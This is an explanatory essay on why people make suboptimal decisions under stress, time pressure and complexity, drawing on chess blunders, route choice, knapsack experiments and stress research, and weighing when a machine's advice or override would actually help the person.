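# Human Suboptimal Decisions Under Stress and Complexity, and Whether Machines Should Correct Them

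## What makes a decision suboptimal?

A suboptimal decision is a choice that serves the chooser's own goals less well than another option available at the time. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study such decisions, with particular attention to two conditions that people often blame for them, stress and problems too complicated to think through. For some problems, a computer can now find a good answer faster than a person can, in time to show the person that answer or act on it. Whether it should do either depends first on what makes one choice worse than another, and by whose standard.

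Chess offers an unusually clear example of a suboptimal decision. In the seventh game of the 2024 world championship in Singapore, the champion, Ding Liren, had seven seconds left to make his fortieth move, the last before the players received more time. He moved his king toward the centre. According to *World Championship Game 7*, a report by the international chess federation, FIDE, this was a huge blunder, and a knight move would have given him very good chances of a draw. Seven seconds is ample time for a chess engine, a type of program that has outplayed the best humans for about two decades, but the rules barred Ding from consulting one.

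Suboptimal decisions are easier to identify in chess because the players agree on things that people often dispute elsewhere. Both know what counts as success, the rules define every legal move, and both can see the whole position. Outside chess, someone has to say what the goal was before anyone can say that a choice failed to meet it.

### Goals, options and information

An optimal choice is the available action that best serves the person's own goals, given what the person could have known at the time. Suppose a driver has two routes into town. Route A always takes 40 minutes. Route B takes 25 minutes with probability 0.7 and 65 minutes with probability 0.3, for an average of 37 minutes. A driver who wants to minimize total driving time over the year should take B. A driver who must reach a court hearing within 45 minutes should take A, because B would be too slow three times in ten. If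 the deadline were 30 minutes, B would be the better choice, because A would always be too slow.

A navigation system that always recommends the route with the lower average travel time would be right for the commuter and wrong for the driver with the 45-minute deadline. To correct this, the system would need information about the hearing. More traffic data would not help, because the roads are the same in all three cases.

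Lacking information is different from reasoning badly. Suppose live data show each morning whether B is clear. A commuter with those data should take B on clear days and A on the others, for an average of 29.5 minutes. A commuter without them who takes B and sits in a 65-minute jam has had bad luck but has not chosen badly. A machine that uses better data to redirect that commuter is providing information, not correcting a reasoning error, although the two kinds of help look the same to the driver.

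*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) combines these pieces in one formula. A person picks an action x from a set of options X. Given the information I, each action leads to consequences with probability distribution F(· | x; I). A function u ranks these distributions by the person's own objectives, and the best choice is the x in X that maximizes u(F(· | x; I)). In the example, X contains the two routes, F gives the probabilities of the travel times on each route, and the commuter and the driver with a deadline differ only in u.

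That formula does not include the actual outcome. Ding's blunder did not lose him the game, because the challenger, Gukesh D, failed to find the win and the game was drawn. Two years later, Gukesh was the champion. *WCC 2026 Round 5* (2026), from the chess site Lichess, reports that in the fifth game of the 2026 match he was behind on the clock in a level position, moved his queen to the wrong square and lost. The half-point difference between the two players' results came from their opponents' play.

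People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described other people's medical decisions and money gambles to subjects, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. They still tended to rate decisions more favourably when the outcome was good. The first experiment originally had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication, found the effect again among 692 people online. People can make the same error when they judge a machine's advice, or a person's refusal of it, by how one case turned out.

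*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* argues that a lottery winner deserves congratulation for good luck but no praise for foresight, and that if anything both winners and losers deserve blame for playing, since a ticket returns far less on average than it costs. The first claim seems right, but the second assumes that the player wanted money. Someone who pays a small sum for a week of daydreaming may have got exactly what they paid for, and a machine that talked them out of buying the ticket would have made the same error as the navigation system did about the hearing.

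### Three ways to go wrong

Bernheim and colleagues use their formula to classify the ways a decision process can fail. In a characterization failure, the person misunderstands the options or their consequences. For example, a driver has never heard of route B, or wrongly believes that it jams one day in twenty. In a judgment failure, the person pursues the wrong objective, as when the driver bound for the hearing picks the route with the lower average travel time although only punctuality matters that morning. In an optimization failure, the person has the facts and the goal right but still fails to find the best option, perhaps because the driver miscalculates or never compares the routes.

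The 2026 match has a good example of the first kind. In the ninth game, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, had a large advantage but very little time. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), he pushed a pawn without noticing that his opponent's queen defended another pawn from the far side of the sixth rank. He lost his advantage, and the players agreed to a draw nine moves later. Sindarov had the right goal but misjudged what his move would lead to.

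Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a failure of judgment. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give health too little weight. An investigator might show that the drinkers never think about health although they care about it, hold false beliefs about the risks, or misunderstand how those risks affect the length and quality of life. Each of these is a failure to grasp consequences, which facts can expose. But if a person knows all of this and still thinks the pleasure is worth the risk, no further fact will show that they are wrong. This limits what a machine can claim to correct. It can point out a missed route or an arithmetic error, but to tell a fully informed person that they want the wrong thing, it would have to rely on somebody else's values.

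A faulty process can also lead to the right option. The commuter who wrongly believes that B never jams takes B, which does have the lower average travel time. A machine that observes only the choice cannot distinguish this driver from one who compared the averages, and the difference will matter when the odds of a jam change.

### Improvable choices and the cost of thinking

Route B is three minutes faster than route A on average. A visitor who will make the trip only once, and who needs five minutes in a parked car to work that out, will arrive later than if they had just taken A. Taking A without calculating is therefore sensible, even though someone who thinks faster would have taken B.

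Bernheim and colleagues call a choice like the visitor's improvable, meaning that a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to optimize would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable in this sense, but an improvable choice is not a mistake if the shortcut behind it was worth taking given the effort of thinking. They also prefer the milder word because an outsider can seldom establish whether a shortcut saved enough effort to be worthwhile or was just a poor habit. Even identifying improvable choices proved hard in their experiments. A computer that does the sum with almost no effort can therefore improve the visitor's choice even if the visitor made no mistake, provided that reading its advice takes less time than doing the sum.

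The idea that thinking is scarce goes back to Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who coined the term "bounded rationality" for choosing sensibly with limited time, information and computing power. Much economic theory had treated people as if they compared every option and took the best. Simon replied that for many problems nobody can do this. A patient child can work through all the possibilities in noughts and crosses, but no human can do so in chess, even though both games are finite and have no hidden information.

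In such cases, people set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it, which Simon named satisficing in 1956, from "satisfy" and "suffice". If nothing turns up for a while, they adjust the level. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found some form of this among 97 percent of 628 used-car dealers. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3 percent if the car had not sold after 24 days. If the best option is worth U* and a satisficer finds an option that meets their minimum of A, they give up at most U* − A, before counting the effort saved.

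Later researchers counted the effort of thinking as part of the problem, and defined the best way to decide as the one whose expected result, minus that effort, is highest. On this view, a shortcut can be the best possible use of a limited mind. This trade-off is hard to make in practice. Ding spent 25 minutes on his reply to an unexpected seventh move, and later in the game he had 27 minutes for 21 moves while Gukesh had 52 minutes. He also had to judge during the game whether the reply was worth 25 minutes, and working that out perfectly would have taken even more time.

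Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, goes further and argues that simple rules sometimes produce better decisions than elaborate calculation. In the example of the two routes, a commuter might know A's fixed time but know B only from nine past trips. If the commuter averages those trips, four or more jams will push the average above 40 minutes and lead the commuter to switch wrongly to A. This happens in about 27 percent of such records. A simpler rule is to choose the road that was quicker more often. That rule goes wrong when five or more of the nine trips met a jam, which happens about 10 percent of the time. The simpler rule is more accurate here because it ignores detail that is mostly noise in so short a record.

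The crude rule would work badly on a different road. If a jam on B meant 165 minutes instead of 65, B would average 67 minutes, and a commuter following the rule would still take it nine times in ten. Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the term ecological rationality for the idea that a rule's success depends on its surroundings. Their objection has little force against a machine that has logged thousands of trips on roads that stay the same, but much more when there are few records or conditions have changed since they were collected.

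### Stress, time pressure and complexity

At move forty of a world championship game, Ding faced a difficult position with seven seconds left. The word "pressure" can describe all of this because it covers at least three things. Acute stress is the short-term response of body and mind to a threat or a demand. Time pressure is a shortage of time for the choice at hand, and a person can be calm under it. A problem is complex when many options, long chains of consequences or difficult trade-offs make the best answer hard to find.

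Stress, time pressure and complexity can each occur without the others. A patient waiting overnight for a biopsy result may be badly stressed but have no deadline to meet and no problem to solve. Two friends playing one-minute chess are very short of time but enjoying themselves. An employee with three months to choose among dozens of pension funds faces a complex problem without stress or time pressure.

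Stress, time pressure and complexity tend to occur together in real incidents, partly because one can cause another. A complicated chess position takes time to work through, and running low on time can be frightening. This makes such incidents poor evidence of which condition caused a mistake. FIDE blames nerves for Gukesh letting the win slip, but also mentions that he was low on time and that the endgame was not easy. Gukesh himself attributed one of his bad moves to a miscalculation. Nobody can tell from the moves which it was. Experimenters can vary one condition while holding the others constant, and their results for stress are more mixed than chess commentary suggests.

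The kind of difficulty a person faces affects what help is useful. More time or a quick answer helps someone who is short of time, and calculation helps someone with a complex problem, but these may do little for someone who is simply frightened. A machine that treats a racing pulse as a sign of bad judgment may interrupt someone who is choosing well.

### Forms of steering

Steering is any act by a machine meant to move a person toward the action that it computes to be best. The lightest form is an attention signal, which warns that a decision matters without recommending an action, like a lamp beside a chessboard that lights up at critical moments. An action signal tells the person which action to take, such as a particular knight move or the next left turn. A nudge changes how the options are presented without removing any of them or greatly changing the incentives, as when a navigation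 app lists the quicker route first. A narrowed menu leaves some options out, so that a driver sees only two of twenty possible routes. A machine can also change the person's surroundings, for instance by holding back phone calls while a driver crosses a busy junction. In an override, the machine acts in the person's place or blocks the person's action, as an automatic emergency brake does.

Some of these interventions require much more knowledge of the person than others. To light the lamp, the machine only has to detect that the next move matters a lot. To recommend route B, it needs information about whether the driver has a hearing to attend. If it takes over the driving instead, the driver may have no chance to mention one.

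## What does stress do to decisions?

Suppose the driver bound for court has damp hands and a racing heart. A car with the right sensors could detect both and choose the route instead, on the assumption that stress has spoiled the driver's judgment. A psychological theory supports that assumption, but experiments have confirmed some parts of the theory and repeatedly failed to confirm others.

### The stress response

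Acute stress starts when a person perceives a threat, which can be physical, such as pain, or social, such as a hostile audience. The sympathetic nervous system reacts first, triggering the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and within seconds the heart speeds up and the palms sweat. In a slower reaction, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland just below it release a second hormone. This second hormone makes the adrenal glands above the kidneys produce cortisol, which makes stored energy available. Cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*). Someone who decides in the first minute of an emergency is therefore in a different physical state from someone who decides half an hour later.

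Experimenters usually produce stress with ice water or an audience. In the cold pressor test, participants hold a hand or forearm in near-freezing water for up to three minutes, while a comparison group uses lukewarm water. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants give a speech, often as if applying for a job, and then do mental arithmetic in front of judges who show no sympathy. The comparison group might read an article aloud and do sums without an audience. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) note in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* that the speech test produces stronger cortisol and mood responses than the cold pressor test. Experimenters often measure cortisol in saliva to check that the procedure worked.

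Participants are randomly assigned to the ice water, so if the two groups then choose differently, the stress is probably the cause. Surveys are weaker evidence of cause, because people with stressful lives differ from other people in many other ways.

According to the standard theory, stress weakens the influence of the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control, so people fall back on habit and chase immediate or risky rewards. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes two mechanisms that the psychologists Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand discussed in 2016. Stress may alter the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, which would draw people toward large, quick gains and away from considering losses. It may also weaken prefrontal control, so that people decide unsystematically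 and without considering all the options. The driver bound for court might then take the usual road without thinking, or gamble on route B because it could save 15 minutes.

### Memory, flexibility and self-control

The theory is best supported for executive functions, the mental abilities that make planned action possible. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. Each effect is the stressed group's average score minus the unstressed group's, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. A negative number means the stressed group did worse.

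| Ability | Example of what a test requires | Effect of stress | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Say whether a letter matches the one several letters back | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Attend to one thing and ignore distractions | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | Hold back a key press at a signal | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

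These effects are modest. A difference of −0.20 puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The working memory result is based on 34 experiments, but the flexibility result is based on only six, with a combined 280 participants.

The effect of stress on working memory was −0.30 when the test placed a high load on memory, but only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when the load was lower. Stress therefore seems to do most harm to people who already have a lot to keep in mind. A driver replanning a journey with four stops, for example, has much more to remember than one choosing between two familiar roads. Each step up a five-level scale of stressor severity also went with a further loss of about 0.13 in working memory.

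The improvement in response inhibition conflicts with the simple explanation that stress weakens self-control, since holding back an action also depends on the prefrontal cortex. It is also the least certain of the four results. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same title as the meta-analysis, Dang (2017) objected that Shields and his co-authors had put several tests of inhibition in the wrong categories, so the split between harm and benefit could be misleading. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories came from earlier research and that Dang's alternative has little support in the literature. The dispute barely affects the results for working memory and flexibility.

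Cortisol alone does not explain the harm. Shields and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which people received a dose of cortisol without any stressor. Even a fairly small dose can raise cortisol four or five times as much as a stressful task does, yet the doses had no overall effect on executive functions. Stress harmed working memory more as the delay before the test grew, while the effect of a cortisol dose changed from harmful to helpful after about an hour. Stressors that raised cortisol more did not reliably do more harm. Even a perfect measurement of cortisol would therefore be a poor measure of how well someone was thinking.

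### Risk

Stress can weaken working memory without changing what a person chooses, or change how much risk they take without making their choices worse. The best evidence that stressed people do choose worse is a 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand. They pooled 32 experiments and found that stress had a significant effect only where seeking rewards and taking risks put people at a disadvantage. In the Game of Dice Task, for example, a player can bet on a single number, which pays the most but comes up only one time in six, or on a group of numbers, which pays less but wins more often. A player who keeps betting on single numbers will usually lose money.

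A score in such a game does not reveal why a player did badly. The player may like risk, care less about losses or simply choose more erratically. To separate these possibilities, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, had 120 people make 150 choices on each of two days, after either ice water or lukewarm water. Most of the choices were between a coin toss that could win or lose money and a guaranteed zero. The researchers then described each person's choices with three numbers:

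- The first, ρ, measures how the value of money changes with the amount. A gain of x dollars has a subjective value of x^ρ, so if ρ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
- The second, λ, measures loss aversion. A loss of x dollars has a subjective value of −λx^ρ, so if λ is 2, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases.
- The third, μ, measures consistency. The probability of taking the gamble is 1/(1 + e^(−μD)), where D is the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure option. At μ = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at high values the person nearly always takes the option they value more.

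Without stress, the averages were 0.92 for ρ, 2.22 for λ and 25.9 for μ. With stress, they were 0.92, 2.19 and 25.8. On these figures, a person who stood to lose $10 on a coin toss would need a possible win of about $23.80 to find the bet worth taking, and about $23.40 after the ice water. The 95 percent intervals are compatible with average changes of up to about 13 percent in loss aversion (λ) and 17 percent in consistency (μ). The method could detect changes, since λ rose to 2.57 on the second day, after a few days and some practice. That change was far larger than the one after the ice water, and it raised the necessary win to about $27.90.

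*Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) found no significant change in risk attitudes after a group version of the speech test, which might be expected to have more effect than ice water, a fairly mild stressor. The preregistered experiment, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, had 194 participants. They made their choices 35 minutes after the stress began, when cortisol should have been near its peak. A further analysis, which could measure evidence for no effect as well as against it, found substantial evidence that risk attitudes did not change. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect nine times in ten, but could have missed a small one.

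They also explain how careless choices can look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose a list has ten rows, each offering a safer and a riskier coin toss, and the riskier one improves from row to row. A person who prefers the safer toss in the first three rows will make three safe choices. If they pick the wrong option one time in ten, they will average 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4 safe choices and seem more cautious than they are. With the same error rate, someone who prefers the safer toss in seven rows will average 6.6 and seem less cautious than they are. If stress makes people slip more often, an experimenter who only counts safe choices could report a shift in either direction even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

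Slips of this kind may help explain why earlier findings conflict so much. Of the 16 experiments that Parslow and Rose list, five found no significant effect. Another five found more risk taking, though sometimes only in part of the sample, such as people with high social anxiety. Three found more caution in some people or some kinds of gamble, and three found both more risk taking and more caution, depending on the timing, the person's sex or the size of the risk. Only two took any account of slips, and most had fewer than 100 participants.

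Researchers have often proposed sex as the missing explanation. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* describes several studies in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious. It also describes one in which stress made men more cautious, another in which it did not make women more cautious, and others that found no difference between the sexes. Parslow and Rose saw slightly more caution among stressed women in an exploratory analysis, but their further tests were inconclusive. This evidence gives little justification for a machine to adjust its advice by sex.

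Timing is another candidate. Mulay and colleagues had 40 people do subtractions in a brain scanner, with time limits that kept falling below their average time and an on-screen reminder of how badly they were doing. Immediately afterwards, the participants chose between sure payments and gambles. As the standard theory predicts, part of the prefrontal cortex was less active after the stressful task than after an easier one. Yet the participants took fewer risks after the stressful task, choosing the gamble 37.1 percent of the time instead of 40.9 percent. Neither rate was better, because the gambles and the sure payments had the same average payout.

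The researchers attribute this caution to the fast, adrenaline-driven part of the stress response. An earlier experiment, also with 40 people, is consistent with this. Participants were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after stress and bolder after 28 minutes, when cortisol would have been high. But Parslow and Rose found no change at 35 minutes, and Starcke and Brand found no statistically significant effect of timing in their meta-analysis.

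Some evidence suggests that stress makes people respond less well to the odds, rather than making them seek risk. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* (December 2024) reports a gambling task in which players could vary their bets as the odds changed. Stressed players adjusted their bets to the odds less well than the others did. This looks like a failure of reasoning, since a player who wants to win should usually bet more when the odds improve. But the two groups differed on no other measure in the task, so the finding needs to be replicated.

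Stress may leave people's attitudes to risk unchanged but make it harder for them to work out which risks are worth taking. This would fit the null results from simple coin tosses with stated odds, the poor choices in more demanding games, and the impairment of working memory under heavy load. Varying stress and the difficulty of the same gamble independently would test this better than comparing different games.

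### Impatience

If stressed people chase quick rewards, they should prefer €20 now to €40 in a month more often than calm people do. Psychologists measure this impatience as k in the formula A/(1 + kD), which gives the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. A person with a k of 1 per month values €40 in a month at €20 today. A person with a k of 0.5 values it at about €26.70 and would rather wait.

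Forbes and colleagues found 11 experiments that induced acute stress and then measured impatience about money. These gave 14 estimates, because some experiments tested more than one group. The average difference was −0.18 (95 percent interval −0.57 to 0.20), where positive numbers mean more impatience under stress. The estimate leans slightly toward patience, but the interval includes both a moderate effect in that direction and a small one toward impatience. The type of stressor, the participants' sex and whether the money was real made no detectable difference.

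A meta-analysis published a decade earlier had linked stress to impatience much more strongly. But most of its 16 studies did not put people under acute stress and compare them with an unstressed group, and some relied on questionnaires about people's lives. Someone who is short of money may have a stressful life and also a good reason to want €20 today. Such a correlation cannot show that a stressful moment makes people impatient, or that a machine would help by delaying their purchases.

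### Habit and time pressure

The claim about habit comes largely from experiments by the psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf. Participants learned that certain actions brought certain rewards. The experimenters then made one reward undesirable, as a favourite food becomes when someone eats too much of it, and watched whether participants kept acting to obtain it. Stressed participants did so more than others, whether the stress came before they learned the actions or after the reward had lost its appeal. This is a poor choice because the person keeps working for something they no longer want.

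Later researchers have had trouble replicating the effect. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, cite a recent replication attempt that found no difference between stressed and unstressed people. They also describe studies in which stress strengthened habits only in people with a large cortisol response or a poor working memory. They report two experiments of their own with 129 participants, one using the speech test and the other combining physical and social stress.

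The participants first learned which of two keys would turn a picture's background blue or orange. After the stress, they saw each of eight pictures 98 times and learned to press one key for it, either to win money or to avoid losing it. In the last phase, no money was at stake, and the participants had to produce the colours again, sometimes by pressing the key they had not practised for that picture. A strong habit would cause errors or slow responses on those trials. Zwosta and colleagues found no sign that stress strengthened the habits, although their sample gave them about a 90% chance of detecting even a small effect on errors.

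The researchers recruited the participants in 2016 and 2018 but did not publish the results until September 2025. If other null results have been equally slow to appear, the older literature probably exaggerates the shift to habit under stress. But a single session of key presses may not produce a habit like that of a commuter who has driven the same road for years.

Time pressure has a better-supported link to habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, May 2026) cites earlier work in which habits dominated when people had to act fast and deliberate choices took over when they had more time. Its own experiment shows that even very fast choices can be flexible. Sixty people pressed keys matching lights in four positions, with 600 milliseconds for each response and thousands of responses over two days.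 In half of the blocks, the lights followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, so participants learned the sequence of movements through repetition.

Occasionally two lights appeared together, and participants chose between them. One brought a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and participants knew which positions were rewarded more often. Sometimes the better light was also the next in the sequence, so habit and goal agreed. Wagner and colleagues found that participants used the habit when it suited their goal and held it back when it did not. A model of their choices and response times suggests that they began with a bias toward the habitual key when it was also the better one.

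The deadline never changed, so the experiment cannot show how much better people would have done with more time. The participants were under time pressure but had not gone through a stress test, and picking one of two lights is far easier than finding a chess move with seven seconds left. Still, the result is evidence against treating every quick, habitual action as a mistake. A machine that interrupted habits just because they were fast would often interrupt the right response.

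### Can stress improve a decision?

Most of these experiments measure tendencies such as boldness or impatience, which can help or harm a person. A few researchers have tried to measure the quality of decisions directly. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) gave 119 students either the group speech test or a calm version of it, then problems that had a standard for good answers. For example, a good decision maker should make the same choice whether a description emphasizes an option's benefits or its drawbacks, and should know how far to trust their own knowledge. People who score well on these problems report fewer bad outcomes in life, such as a night in jail or an unplanned pregnancy.

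The stressed students did better, scoring about 106 on a scale where the unstressed average was 100. The standardised difference was 0.41, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.79 that only just excludes zero. This is one experiment with students at one university, which is too little evidence to recommend stress before an important decision. The stressed group's scores also varied more, which suggests that stress may have helped some people much more than others. If so, an average effect, whether good or bad, would be a poor guide for a machine deciding whether to interrupt a particular person.

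The researchers suggest a way to reconcile their result with the common experience of regretting a choice made under stress. Stress might leave people able to recognise a good decision but strengthen temptations and intensify bad moods, so that they act against what they know. The pooled experiments on impatience give this idea little support, at least for decisions about money.

### Cockpits and emergency wards

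Laboratory stress differs from an emergency in ways that matter for decisions. The ice water has nothing to do with the gamble that follows, so a participant can put it out of mind, whereas a pilot with an engine fire has to think about the source of the stress. Participants also risk little beyond discomfort and a few dollars. Most are young, and many experimenters exclude people who smoke, take medication or have an illness, because these can disturb cortisol. This screening makes the biology easier to study but leaves a sample unlike the night staff of an emergency ward.

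Some of these differences could make stress more harmful outside the laboratory, and others could make it less harmful. In the experiments on working memory, harsher stressors caused more impairment, and real danger can be harsher than anything an ethics committee would allow. The most severe category that Shields and colleagues used included 90 minutes of induced hypothermia and an hour as a mock prisoner of war. But pilots and doctors have practised for emergencies, and a well-learned procedure demands less of working memory than a new problem does. A student's difficulty with an unfamiliar memory test under stress is therefore weak evidence of how stress affects a nurse who has done the same resuscitation a hundred times.

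On a crowded night in a hospital, stress is mixed with time pressure and hard problems, as it is in a chess match. Doctors also face more interruptions and get less sleep. Researchers can't assign emergencies at random, so they look for events that cause strong stress at a known time.

A parachute jump is one such event. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reports that military cadets did better on a test of sequential processing and visual search after a jump. In laboratory studies, stress harms working memory on average, but the cadets' test may tap simpler skills that are less vulnerable to stress. The cadets were also tested after they had landed, so their results are not a close measure of how well they would decide what to do if a parachute failed to open. Simulators can come closer to that kind of decision, because an experimenter can add an alarm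 without adding to the workload, or add to the workload without an alarm, although the crew will still know that their lives are not at risk.

Damp hands are therefore weak evidence that the driver on the way to court is choosing badly. Acute stress tends to impair working memory and flexibility, which people need when they have to keep track of many facts or abandon a plan that has stopped working. But there is no general rule that stressed people choose worse, and there is little reason to expect it when the choice is between two familiar roads. The difficulty of the problem is probably a better indicator of whether help would be useful than the driver's pulse.

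## What does complexity do to decisions?

Choosing which of ten parcels to load into a small van is much harder than choosing between two familiar roads. A problem can be hard because it has many options, long chains of consequences or difficult trade-offs, or because a large share of its options are errors. These features belong mostly to the problem rather than the person, so a machine can often measure them without monitoring the person's heart rate.

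### Options that multiply

The driver can either load a parcel or leave it behind, so each additional parcel doubles the number of possible loads. Ten parcels allow 1,024 loads, twenty allow more than a million, and thirty allow more than a billion.

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items. Here, the items' values represent delivery fees in euros, their weights are in kilograms, and the van can carry 265 kilograms.

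| Parcel | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The parcels run from the highest fee per kilogram to the lowest, so an obvious rule is to load them from left to right until nothing else fits. That puts A to E in the van and earns €322. There is room for another 42 kilograms, but the lightest parcel left weighs 43. The best load is B, E and H, which weighs exactly 265 kilograms and earns €375. Another load, A, C, D, F and H, earns €372 but shares only one parcel with it. A driver who has found this €372 load cannot improve it by swapping one parcel for another, so has little reason to suspect a better load exists.

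Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight problems of this kind, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. The participants found the best load in only 37.4 percent of attempts, but their loads were worth 97.4 percent of the best on average, compared with 85.3 percent for filling the knapsack at random. They came closer to the best value on the problems that fewer of them solved. Most of their loads could therefore be improved, but only slightly, so a machine that corrected every one would intervene often and gain little each time.

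The researchers scored each problem's difficulty as the smallest number of parcels that someone must put in first so that the left-to-right rule then completes the best load. A problem scores zero if the rule finds the best load unaided, and the example above scores three. Bossaerts and colleagues report that about 77 percent of participants solved the problems that scored zero, but only about 7 percent solved those that scored four, although they put more effort into the harder ones.

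That score works only for packing. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) used a more general measure, based on how tight a problem's constraints are. It is easy to tell whether some load of the van can earn €200, because many loads do. It is also easy to rule out €500, because even the best-paying parcel earns less than €1.50 per kilogram. It is hard to tell whether a load can earn €374. Franco and colleagues compared packing with two other tasks, finding a short enough route through 20 cities and setting switches so that every bulb in a row lights up. In all three, people made more mistakes when the constraints were neither loose nor very tight. In the route and switch tasks, where people could move on when they liked, they did worse on these problems despite spending longer on them.

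A computer can estimate this kind of difficulty from a problem's description, without solving it, so it could warn a person that a decision is hard before it has an answer to recommend. But the estimate is an average over many random problems with equally tight constraints, so it can be wrong for a particular problem.

### Chess positions with known answers

Unlike the knapsack problems used in laboratory experiments, chess is a game that millions of people already play, and they leave a record of every move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) identifies which moves were errors in positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these positions by working backward from the end of the game. The results form a tablebase, which gives the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly. An ordinary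 chess engine, by contrast, usually cannot guarantee that its preferred move is best.

The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out lost positions, where no move can be a blunder by this definition. They took 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players.

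They then calculated the blunder potential of each position, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 of them are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9, and someone who moved at random would go wrong 90 percent of the time. Real players do better. Suppose that a player is 15 times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The 18 blunders then have a combined weight of 18 and the two sound moves a combined weight of 30, so the player errs 18 times in 48, or 37.5 percent of the time. Writing b for blunder potential and c for the preference for sound moves, the general formula is:

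error rate = b/(c − (c − 1)b)

A c of about 15 fits the amateurs best and a c of about 100 fits the top players. For amateurs, the formula gives an error rate of about 6 percent at a blunder potential of 0.5 and 37.5 percent at 0.9. For top players, it gives about 1 percent and 8 percent. This implies that top players err more often in a very dangerous position than amateurs do in a moderately dangerous one. The formula ignores that some blunders are much more tempting than others, but it fits the overall error rates well.

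In the records, a position's difficulty could affect how often players blundered more than a large gap in skill did. Chess players have Elo ratings based on their results, and a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97 percent of the points. Yet amateurs rated 1,200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1,800 who faced positions with a blunder potential just 0.2 higher. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples given, they had a forced win, so they had nothing to gain by giving it up.

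Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They tested it on amateur decisions, exactly half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the program knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |
| The player's remaining time | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
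| All measures of difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

The other measures of difficulty covered the opponent's next move. If most of the opponent's replies to a blunder would give the advantage back, the player may find the blunder harder to recognize. These measures added only two percentage points, and extending them to later moves added nothing. This may be true only of positions with few pieces and very fast games, where players have little time to look far ahead.

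Skill mattered more among players facing exactly the same position. In 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone predicted errors with 62 percent accuracy. Ratings are therefore useful to a tournament organiser choosing players, but they are of little use in a machine that monitors one person's decisions, because that person's skill hardly changes from one move to the next while the danger of the position can change completely.

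People are not very good at recognising this danger in other people's games. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the program. But the program needed the tablebase to calculate blunder potential, and in most decisions outside chess, nobody has a complete list of which options are mistakes.

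### Time on the chess clock

The amateurs in this part of the study had three minutes each for the whole game. Their error rate barely changed while they had more than about ten seconds left, then rose sharply as the clock approached zero. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left still blundered less often than players who had over a minute but faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Extra time reduced errors proportionally more for stronger players, and less for players at every level when the blunder potential was high.

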